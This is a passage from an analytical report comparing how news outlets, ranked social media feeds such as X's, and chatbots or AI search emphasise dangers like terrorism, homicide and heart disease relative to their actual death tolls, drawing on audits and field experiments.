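Pachur's evidence has limits too. The two newer studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and comparing ranks can miss errors that leave the order unchanged. When Pachur added eight datasets that had measured people's estimates but not media coverage, the evidence against a media effect became inconclusive. He also separates estimates of frequency from feelings of risk, and the media might still influence those feelings. The imbalance in coverage is well established, but its effect on how many deaths people think a danger causes is doubtful.

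### Coverage since 1999

Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the newspaper count on a much larger scale. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, he searched 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020 for keywords related to 14 risks. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death, nearly 12,000 times as many per death as heart disease.

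Isch also found that coverage of sensational risks was more negative in tone than coverage of chronic disease, which was fairly neutral. Articles about chronic disease usually advised individuals to change their behaviour, while those about sensational risks focused on what governments could do.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths in 2023 with articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covers the 12 most common causes and three others that the media report on heavily: terrorism, homicide and drug overdoses. Together they accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. All the shares below are shares of these 15 causes. For the Times, the representation ratios work out as follows:

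| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Homicide | just under 1% | about 42% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 18% | about 26,000 |

Homicide's share of coverage is calculated from the published ratio of 43. The terrorism figure comes from Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), which also reports that homicide made up 52% of the coverage at Fox News. Such differences between outlets are small compared with the gap between any outlet's coverage and the death statistics. Readers of a liberal paper and a conservative site see roughly the same selection of deaths.

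### Why the terrorism ratio is so large

Our World in Data puts the ratio for terrorism at 18,240, not 26,000. Terrorism killed 16 people in the US in 2023, or 0.00068% of the roughly 2.35 million deaths from the 15 causes. Rounding that share up to 0.001% before dividing gives a figure close to the published one. This rounding changes the ratio for terrorism by thousands but would barely affect the ratio for cancer.

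If coverage had stayed the same, one more attack that killed 16 people would have halved the ratio, as would a broader definition of terrorism that included one more mass shooting of that size. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023) explains that the Global Terrorism Database, for example, excludes most American school shootings. If 3,000 people had died, about as many as in the attacks of September 11, 2001, the same share of coverage would have given a ratio of about 140. The ratio can't be calculated for a year without any terrorism deaths.

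An earlier version of the comparison covered 1999 to 2016, including 2001. Nieman Lab (2019) gives its ratios as about 3,900 for terrorism and 31 for homicide. Although the two versions did not use identical newspapers and methods, their homicide ratios are fairly close. Their terrorism ratios are not, as you would expect if a handful of deaths can change the terrorism ratio substantially.

Subtracting each cause's share of deaths from its share of coverage avoids dividing by a tiny number and shows better what fills the newspaper. In the Times, homicide's share of coverage exceeds its share of deaths by about 41 percentage points and terrorism's by 18, while heart disease's falls short by 26. Dividing the shares instead makes terrorism the most distorted subject by a factor of 600, and is the better guide to how much attention each death gets.

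The methodology document, Acisu's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), explains that an article counts towards a cause of death if the keywords for that cause appear in it more than once. A story about insulin prices therefore counts towards diabetes, even if nobody in it died. Stories about terrorism abroad count towards terrorism, so the ratio compares worldwide coverage with American deaths. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, so the Times's 18% must include many articles about that attack, but the denominator leaves out the roughly 1,200 people it killed.

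The published search for heart disease also contains a misspelling, "hease heart", which would have missed some articles if the team ran it in that form. But the search would have had to miss more than nine in ten articles to explain the shortfall in coverage. Acisu also ran the searches on more than 200 American outlets. Cancer and COVID-19 got more coverage there and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was similar. Coverage didn't match deaths worldwide either, because malaria and tuberculosis received almost no attention.

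### Fear of crime and crime news

Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey as evidence that this coverage affects people. Among Americans who often got local crime news, 33% were extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 19% of those who sometimes got it and 10% of those who rarely did.

Similar numbers could arise if worried people seek out crime news. Suppose that 20% of adults are very worried about crime for reasons unrelated to the news, such as a burglary. If 60% of the worried and 30% of everyone else often follow crime news, then 33% of frequent followers will be very worried, compared with 12.5% of other people, even though the news has frightened nobody. A high crime rate could also increase both worry and news following, as Doob and Macdonald found with television viewing in Toronto.

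Beliefs about crime trends are a second piece of evidence. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that there was more crime nationally than the year before, although crime fell a lot over the period. It is harder to blame this on worried people choosing crime news, because most of the public made the same mistake. People's own experience shouldn't have produced it either, since on average they were becoming less likely to be victims. News is a plausible source, but politicians also talk about rising crime, and some people may assume that things are getting worse. The experiment on the Focus Online home page showed that a single news item can change what people believe about a crime trend, though the participants who learned that crime was falling felt no safer.

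### Should coverage match deaths?

The debate is about which mismatches between news coverage and deaths are justified. Nobody in it wants a newspaper to cover every cause of death in exact proportion to the number of people it kills. Our World in Data concedes that a paper which constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would be boring and soon go out of business, and that its own articles don't match the scale of the world's problems either.

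One possible reason is that people care about more than the number of deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic described surveys in which people rated hazards on many qualities, and two groups of qualities stood out. The first, which he called "dread", covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and put some people at risk for the benefit of others. The second covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people considered it and the more regulation they wanted. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

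On this view, someone who worries more about terrorism than about heart disease may think terrorism matters more, rather than being mistaken about how many people each kills. But the argument is circular if heavy coverage is what makes people dread terrorism, because their dread can't then justify the coverage. The evidence on whether coverage has this effect is mixed. Pachur cites one study in which differences in risk perception between Americans and Hungarians fitted differences in coverage, and another that followed people over time and found no link.

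A better defence of covering terrorism is that an attack could kill a great many people, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Sixteen deaths in one year are a poor guide to how many people an attack could kill in the next. The number may also be low partly because the public takes the threat seriously and pays for policing. A longer period gives a fairer estimate, and from 1999 to 2016 the ratio was still in the thousands.

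Counting lost years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to people who die young. If the average person who died of one of the 15 causes lost 15 years, and the average homicide victim lost 45, homicide would account for about 3% of the lost years, and its ratio in the Times would fall from 43 to about 14. If terrorism victims also lost 45 years, the ratio for terrorism would fall from about 26,000 to about 9,000.

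The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Scientists urge journalists to acknowledge ‘missing Americans’ lost to early death epidemic* (2026) also covers early deaths. It describes research by a scientist named Bor that compares American death rates with those of other wealthy countries. White Americans in their 20s and 30s die at three times the rate of people that age in those countries, Black Americans at five times, and American Indians and Alaska Natives at eight times. Different policies could presumably prevent these excess deaths. A newspaper that used this measure would write more about the young, but it would need to explain a persistent difference between countries, which rarely produces an event to report.

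The World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) notes that information can save some lives, for example when someone recognises a symptom of cancer or finds help for suicidal thoughts. It therefore makes sense to publish more about the dangers where information helps most. This may justify an imbalance in coverage, but probably not the present one. Heart disease is partly preventable, and readers can do more about their blood pressure than about a terrorist attack. Stories about homicide could help to prevent deaths by changing policy, but a report of one more killing does that only if it includes something about the causes.

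News coverage follows events much more closely than it follows trends in death rates. Death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen dramatically in recent decades, a change that affects far more people than any attack. Yet according to Our World in Data, citing Isch, real changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Journalists defend their choices by saying that news reports change. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same tomorrow. This explains why a paper doesn't report each death, but not why it neglects trends.

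### What distortion can fairly mean

A ratio of coverage share to death share that is far from 1 misleads readers if they treat the amount of coverage as a guide to how much harm a danger does, but it isn't evidence that an editor chose badly. A claim of distortion is more convincing if it holds under different measures of harm. Whether you count deaths or lost years of life, heart disease is still clearly undercovered and terrorism overcovered. Homicide is also heavily overcovered by both measures, but the size of the excess depends much more on what you think a newspaper is for.

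The choice of measure matters less when comparing a feed or chatbot with the articles it draws on:

feed's ratio ÷ newspaper's ratio = feed's share of coverage ÷ newspaper's share of coverage

A cause's share of harm is the same for the paper and the feed, so it cancels out when you compare them. If terrorism makes up 18% of a paper's coverage of these causes and 27% of what a feed shows from that paper, the feed has multiplied terrorism's prominence by 1.5, whether you measure harm in deaths or years.

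You still need a measure of harm to say whether the feed has made the distortion worse, and for dangers with a ratio near 1, the answer can depend on which measure you choose. Accidents caused 7.8% of the deaths in the 2023 comparison and got 9.7% of the Times's coverage, a ratio of 1.24. If accident victims lost a third more years of life than average, accidents would account for 10.4% of lost years and the ratio would be 0.93. A feed that raised accidents' share of coverage to 10% would then increase the distortion if harm is measured in deaths, but reduce it if harm is measured in lost years.

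## What ranked social media feeds do to the issues people worry about

A feed can multiply a danger's share of coverage without anyone at the company intending it, because its formula ranks posts higher when they get more reactions, and some dangers provoke more reactions than others. Much of the best evidence comes from X, which has published its formula and in 2023 let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run experiments without the company's help.

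### How the score works

X's ranked feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't. X says it scores each post, as it did in 2023, with a weighted combination of predicted reactions. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the company added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026.

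According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that code, it makes about sixty predictions per post, including whether the user will reply, block the author or copy the link, and how many seconds they will spend looking. A few thousand posts compete for 35 places. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234.

The table below applies those four weights to two invented posts about the railway station. The alarming post reads "Another stabbing at the station. Who's next?" The informative one gives the station's record of three attacks in ten years, with two million passengers a year. The percentages are the predicted chances that one user will take each action.

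| Action | Weight | Alarming post: chance | Alarming post: points | Informative post: chance | Informative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| **Score** | | | **0.227** | | **0.133** |

The alarming post scores higher because of replies, even though this user is three times as likely to like the informative one and twice as likely to copy its link. People reply because they are frightened, want to blame somebody or think the author is talking nonsense, and the formula gives all of these replies the same weight. The result is also fragile, because the two posts would score about the same if the chance of a report rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

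The formula multiplies the weight for reports by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and doesn't count reports the post has already received. The popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5) is therefore wrong, as JOPR explains. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

The software then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which would leave the alarming post ahead at 0.170. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score. Another step penalises posts that closely resemble each other, which should make it harder for five posts about one stabbing to fill the screen. But when two people follow each other, the weight for replies to their original posts rises from 5 to 20. If the reader and a neighbour followed each other, the alarming post would score 0.827 coming from that neighbour,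 and the informative post would score 0.208.

X can change any of these numbers. In the formula Twitter published in March 2023, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, according to figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026, a reply had 10 times the weight of a like. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that Twitter kept the weights outside the main code because it needed to adjust them often, and that it had already revised them once after publication. Studies of the feed in 2023 therefore tested a different formula from today's.

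### What makes people click and reply

The table assumes that alarm provokes reactions. The evidence for this depends on which reaction you look at.

Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, tested several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, which covered 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. Because the competing headlines led to the same story, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. Each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

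Those are relative changes. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. No reader would notice the difference, but it can still matter when thousands of posts compete for a few dozen places.

Headlines with more frightening words got slightly fewer clicks, although Robertson and colleagues had expected them to get more. Sad words raised the click rate, and angry words had no clear effect. The result for frightening words doesn't fit the common belief that fear sells. Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing, and one possible explanation for the difference is that sharing is public while clicking is private. People may pass on a warning that they wouldn't choose to read themselves. Upworthy's readers may also have been unusually likely to skip frightening headlines,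 because the site promoted itself as a positive news site and crime was not one of the main topics the researchers identified.

Negative news may have an advantage even before the software ranks anything. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that users are more likely to post links to negative articles. This makes the supply of news in feeds more negative and could encourage journalists to write more such articles.

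Replies are a less reliable guide to what people want than clicks are. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users completed a survey about 19 basic values, and researchers compared their answers with the posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. The researchers attribute this to people often reacting to what offends them, which the software counts as interest. A resident who replies to "this town is a war zone" with the actual crime rate could therefore see more posts about crime.

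### What ranking changes in the feed

People also choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of ranking from the effect of that choice by comparing each user's ranked feed with their chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts from each feed for 806 Twitter users, mixed them together and asked the users about each post.

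People who wrote the ranked posts seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, as well as more anxious (0.23) and sadder (0.22). The posts had a smaller effect on readers' own feelings, raising anger by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09. Happiness rose as much as anxiety, by 0.12, so the ranked feed was more emotional in general as well as gloomier.

The 0.12 increase in anxiety, the emotion closest to a sense of danger, is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical ranked post would make a reader more anxious than about 55% of chronological posts would. Users answered right after reading each post, so the study doesn't show whether they were still anxious the next day. The survey also required them to read all twenty posts, but on their phones they might have scrolled past the worst ones.

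Ranking also changes whose posts people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11.3% in the ranked ones. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%.

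Ranking therefore changes which posts people see, as well as their order. A ranked feed may replace the local paper's report of the stabbing with an activist's comment on it, which could be more frightening and is less likely to mention that such attacks are rare. It may also replace the report with a football clip, which makes the danger less prominent. Both studies classified posts by emotion, politics or type of account, not by danger, so neither shows whether crime or heart disease took up a larger share of the ranked feed than of the newspapers.

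### Switching the ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing feed ranking changes people's opinions. Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they recruited Facebook and Instagram users through invitations at the top of their feeds and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. The researchers expected this to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

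Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the share of the average Facebook feed from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, while the share of uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. The chronological feed was more polite but less reliable, so it is not a neutral baseline for judging the effects of ranking.

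None of this measurably changed people's opinions. After three months, users with chronological feeds were about as polarised as users with ranked feeds and knew about as much about politics. You could reasonably have concluded that ranking affects what people see and how long they stay on the platform, but not their opinions.

### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that this conclusion was too quick, because almost everyone in the Meta study had already been using a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid active X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could switch ranking off for some people and on for others.

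The table shows how many percentage points each switch moved people, compared with those who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
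| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. The group that started with ranking had three times as many people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect there. If switching ranking off had reversed the 4.7-point rise, the study would almost certainly have detected it.

The 4.7-point increase is the result most directly related to danger, because the issues it covers include crime as well as inflation and immigration. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and the average score for these issues rose from 37.8% to 42.5%. Plausible values for the increase range from 0.7 to 8.7 points, because the estimate is based on only the 1,206 people who began with a chronological feed.

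The result also isn't about crime alone. If the score averages three issues equally, a 14-point rise in the priority given to immigration would produce the same result even if nobody cared more about crime. Priorities are relative too, so crime can move up a list because health care has moved down. They also don't measure perceived risk, since someone can want the government to do more about crime without thinking they are more likely to become a victim.

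The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. By contrast, the newspaper articles that King and colleagues placed in American outlets shifted Democrats' and Republicans' views about equally. X's ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and people may have been more receptive to posts they already partly agreed with. A feed that amplified warnings about pollution might affect different users.

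Ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with life. This fits agenda-setting research, in which news often changes which problems people think are important without changing their basic loyalties.

### Why the effect might outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. Suppose the feed shows you a post about the station stabbing by Town Crime Watch, an account you have never heard of, and you follow it. A month later you switch to the chronological feed, which shows posts from every account you follow in order of time. You still see Town Crime Watch's posts because you still follow it, and they now include the duller ones that the ranking left out.

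The data partly support this. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists' accounts. After the seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed followed much the same accounts as those who stayed on it.

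If this is right, the Meta study showed only that removing ranking for three months doesn't undo whatever effects years of ranking may have had. It could not rule out those effects, because everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had probably already used ranked feeds for years.

One reason for caution is that people who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same results after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Someone who turns off an algorithm in the settings may react to it differently from someone who never thought about it.

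The number of new followers also looks too small to explain the whole 4.7-point rise in priorities. The share of people who followed a conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, from 8.0% to 11.7%. If these extra followers alone had produced the rise, each would have had to move by more than the full length of the scale. So either people who already followed such accounts added more of them, or the ranked posts changed some opinions directly. If the posts changed opinions directly, the Meta result needs another explanation, perhaps that opinions last longer than the posts that caused them.

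Alternatively, Facebook's ranking may never have had a comparable effect. Facebook and X had different owners, users and ranking formulas, and nobody in the Meta study switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. The X experiment makes the Meta result much weaker evidence that ranking is harmless, but it doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking changed anyone's mind.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

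Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one thing about the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whereas switching on the whole algorithm changes thousands at once. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's ranked X feed, sent the posts to a language model and rearranged them before the user saw them, with a delay of about three seconds.

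The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, distrust of other people and support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used the extension for ten days. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

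In the earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

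The extension also placed short surveys between posts, asking people how they felt at that moment. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more of them raised both by similar amounts. In the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, the differences were not significant.

The study measured four emotions, but fear was not one of them. The closest was calm, which didn't change in either group. This result and the Upworthy trials are both reasons not to treat negative emotions as interchangeable, since a post that makes you furious with the other party may not make you feel unsafe.

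A larger change in exposure didn't come with a larger effect. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings towards the other party changed by similar amounts. The true effects may differ, since both estimates are imprecise, or the added posts may have been unusually powerful, since they came from other participants' feeds and the researchers chose ones that matched the user's politics. About 11 extra posts a day were enough to change people's feelings, when people viewed 158 on average.

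Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X and showed that the order can change feelings about the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own ranking did not change them. These results are compatible because X's ranking adds entertainment as well as politics, and its effect on hostile posts may be weaker than the extension's. The extension study also included only people whose feeds had at least 5% of posts about politics or social issues, and it took place in the months before an election. An equivalent study of perceived danger would recruit people who already see crime posts and test them during a crime wave.

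### Fear of crime

The three field experiments were about politics, and none was designed to measure fear of crime. Most of the direct evidence on social media and fear of crime is correlational. It comes from surveys that test whether fear of crime varies with how much people use social media or how much crime news they see there.

Such surveys have the same problem as the early television studies, and ranking makes it worse. Frightened television viewers had to choose crime programmes themselves, whereas a ranked feed learns from what its users do and chooses for them. Two neighbours might start with identical feeds, but one was burgled last year and spends 20 seconds on every post about crime, while the other scrolls past after two. Within weeks, the first might see ten crime posts a day and the second only one. A survey would then find that the neighbour who sees more crime posts is more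 afraid, even if the posts have had no effect on either of them.

Adjusting for the local crime rate, as Doob and Macdonald did in Toronto, wouldn't help here, because the neighbours live on the same street. Following them over time would help only if the researchers first measured their fear before the feed had adapted to it. Fear may also be both a cause and an effect of what the feed shows. If the posts frighten the burgled neighbour further, that neighbour will spend even longer on the next one, and the feed will supply more.

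The closest experiments suggest that social media might affect beliefs, priorities and passing emotions more easily than a lasting sense of safety. Readers of the false crime statistic on the Focus Online home page believed it but felt no less safe after dark. The anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' study appeared during use and then faded. But seeing a single news item or a week of political hostility is very different from seeing a year of posts about attacks in your own town. Gerbner's idea of resonance, that media have more effect when they match a person's surroundings, would predict a stronger effect from those local posts.

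Researchers could directly test whether ranking affects fear of crime by using a browser extension to move crime posts down the feeds of randomly chosen users for several months. They could then ask all participants how safe they feel after dark and how likely they think they are to become a victim. They would need to ask both while the extension is in use and weeks later, and to include people who are new to ranked feeds, in case the effect of years of ranking is hard to reverse.

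They would also have to repeat it on other platforms. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok." Allen and Tucker added that findings about Twitter from four years earlier might not apply to X. A neighbourhood group where people post about every break-in could frighten its members more than X does, even without ranking.

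## Which issues and sources chatbots and AI search put forward

Unlike a ranked feed, a chatbot usually responds to a user's question. The question sets the subject, but the software still determines which issues the answer mentions and which sources it draws on. Agenda-setting research suggests comparing the issues in these answers with those in the news and testing whether users come to think the same issues are important. Researchers have made the comparison several times but have barely begun to test the effect on users.

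### Voice assistants and shared priorities

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands every day for a week in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They recruited 112 people who mainly got their news by asking Google Assistant for it, 126 who used Facebook and 114 who used the website of NOS, the public broadcaster. Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news.

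The researchers then made daily top-five lists, both for all participants and for each of the three groups, and counted how many of each person's answers appeared on them. For example, if Monday's list was health, housing, climate, crime and education, someone who named health, crime, football, taxes and a royal visit would match two of the five.

Resendez and colleagues found that Google Assistant users agreed with other people least on most of the measures, while Facebook and NOS users hardly differed. They had expected NOS users to agree most and Facebook users least. One explanation they offer is that Facebook may show everyone popular news stories alongside the personalised posts.

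The study doesn't show that Google Assistant made people's priorities diverge. Nobody recorded what it played to them, so we can't tell whether users picked up any issue from it. Participants had also chosen their own source of news and could use others. The researchers adjusted for age, education and political interest, but people who get their news from a smart speaker may differ from NOS readers in other ways.

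Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. If all 352 people had put the same stabbing at the top of their lists, they would have agreed perfectly but still given the stabbing far more weight than heart disease.

### Ordinary questions and personal ones

Geiß (2026) compared the emphasis that chatbots, search engines and news sites gave to issues, candidates and parties during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When the questions were conventional, all three emphasised very similar issues and candidates. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting* reports that Google's results also broadly matched the news during the 2020 American election, although Google weighted some topics differently.

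A chatbot that matches the news this closely also reproduces any distortion in it. If a chatbot matched the New York Times's coverage of causes of death, its users would be no better informed about the relative size of these dangers than the paper's readers.

The chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention, while the news media concentrated on the largest. If chatbots also gave equal attention to the 15 causes of death that Our World in Data compared, each would get 6.7% of the coverage. The ratio of a cause's share of coverage to its share of deaths would fall from the Times's 43 to about 7 for homicide and from 26,000 to about 10,000 for terrorism, while for heart disease it would rise from 0.10 to 0.23. Coverage of all three would still be far from proportionate, but much closer than it is in the Times.

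Geiß found that when questions included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to issues and parties that suited the question. This is probably because a question that mentions nursing leads the software to pages about hospitals, while for a general question about the election it relies mostly on what publishers emphasise.

Personal questions can therefore lead different users to see different issues emphasized. Suppose crime makes up 20% of election news, 35% of the answers a shopkeeper gets and 5% of the answers a nurse gets. If the two kinds of user are equally common, an audit that pooled their answers would show an average of 20%, the same as in the news, even though crime's share is 1.75 times the news share for the shopkeeper and a quarter of it for the nurse.

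Fragmentation doesn't necessarily make people's sense of danger less accurate. The shopkeeper may face more crime than the nurse, and a 75-year-old who mentions their age might get an answer about falls and strokes, which would reflect their own risks better than a front page would. But the details people volunteer may reflect their fears instead of their circumstances. For example, someone who writes "I'm terrified of being stabbed" hasn't given the chatbot any information about how likely that is.

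In a small survey of voters, Geiß found that chatbots had little influence so far, because few people used them and most of those who did asked conventional questions. The second reason may not last, because ChatGPT can already use saved memories of earlier conversations when it searches the web.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), by contrast, found no relationship between the political personas researchers gave ChatGPT and the topics of the news stories it chose. The researchers asked it for three news stories from March 2025. Six of the 30 stories were about the broken ceasefire in Gaza, three about a volcanic eruption in Indonesia and three about a Nintendo game. With only 30 stories, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference. A user's politics may also affect the answer less when the request is for last month's news than when the question is about an election.

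When the researchers repeated the question on another day, the same personas got mostly different stories. Two neighbours who type the same question could therefore get different answers, one about a volcano and the other about a video game, even without personalisation. Auditors who ask each question only once could mistake this variation for a tendency to favour certain stories.

### Search engines and chatbots before the 2024 elections

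The largest of these comparisons is also about politics. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, audited four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two chatbots (ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot). In the week before each of the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, their bots, running from five European countries and 15 American counties, entered neutral queries such as "most important issues US elections 2024". The researchers collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, 77 of them about the American election.

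For the United States, a study of search engines and ChatGPT looked for 15 issues, including violent crime, terrorism, immigration and climate change, and used surveys to determine which party's voters cared more about each. Of the Google results that mentioned an issue, 83% favoured issues more important to Republicans, or 62% when the economy was excluded. The news media also gave those issues more attention, but Google favoured them more strongly. The other search engines were more balanced, and ChatGPT's emphasis was closer to the priorities of the public as a whole.

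ChatGPT may look more balanced than Google partly because of how the researchers measured balance. They read each chatbot answer in full, but only the headline and web address of each search result. A headline usually has room for one issue, while an answer to "What issues should I care the most about" can list ten, so the difference could appear even if both drew on the same articles.

A chatbot can match the public's priorities and still describe dangers inaccurately. One that matched Texans' priorities in the early 1990s would have put increasing emphasis on crime while the crime rate was falling. The results also don't show how prominent crime was, because the researchers grouped issues by party. A large share for Republican issues could come mostly from immigration and the economy.

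The European results better show how much distortion came from the news and how much Google or ChatGPT added. Radical-right parties' share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points higher than their share in the polls and 17 points higher than their share of news coverage. The news accounts for about 13 of the 30 points, and Google's results added the other 17. ChatGPT also mentioned these parties more than their share in the polls would justify, but no more than the news did. The audited version of ChatGPT had no web access, so its emphasis came from its training, and a chatbot that searches the web might give different results.

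### Which sources the answers draw on

How often a chatbot uses news articles partly determines how much of the news media's imbalance it inherits. In a University of Zurich study, *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity 84 questions in German and French about current events. Journalism accounted for 73.2% of the sources ChatGPT cited and 66.5% of Perplexity's.

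The sources ChatGPT cited varied with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked for the most important news, 85.2% of its citations were to journalism. When they asked about a specific fact, 59.5% were, and official sources such as government bodies made up more than 10%. Someone who asks for the latest crime news will therefore probably get the stories newspapers chose to cover, while someone who asks whether knife crime rose last year is more likely to get an answer that uses police statistics.

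Most questions people ask chatbots and AI search aren't about the news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 24,000 conversations from a website where users compare answers from two AI search models. Only 9% of the 366,000 citations were to news outlets. The outlet cited most often was Reuters for OpenAI's models, indiatimes.com for Google's and the BBC for Perplexity's. Users were no more likely to prefer answers with higher-quality news sources, so a company that relied on their ratings would have little reason to improve its sources.

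Chatbots also tend to use fewer outlets than a conventional news search. For *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, daily for a week in May 2025. GPT-4o-Mini returned 1,657 links to 127 websites, while Google News returned 1,677 links to 291. On a typical topic, GPT-4o-Mini linked to about 11 outlets and Google News to about 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used significantly fewer outlets than Google News, but the difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash could have been due to chance. The overall pattern held when the researchers described the user as rich or poor, young or old, or left- or right-wing.

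This narrowing probably matters more for political opinion than for the balance between common and rare dangers. National outlets already report much the same selection of deaths, so using 11 outlets instead of 20 may barely change the share of stories about murder. The researchers also chose the topics, so their audit can't show whether a model left to choose would have picked a war or a disease.

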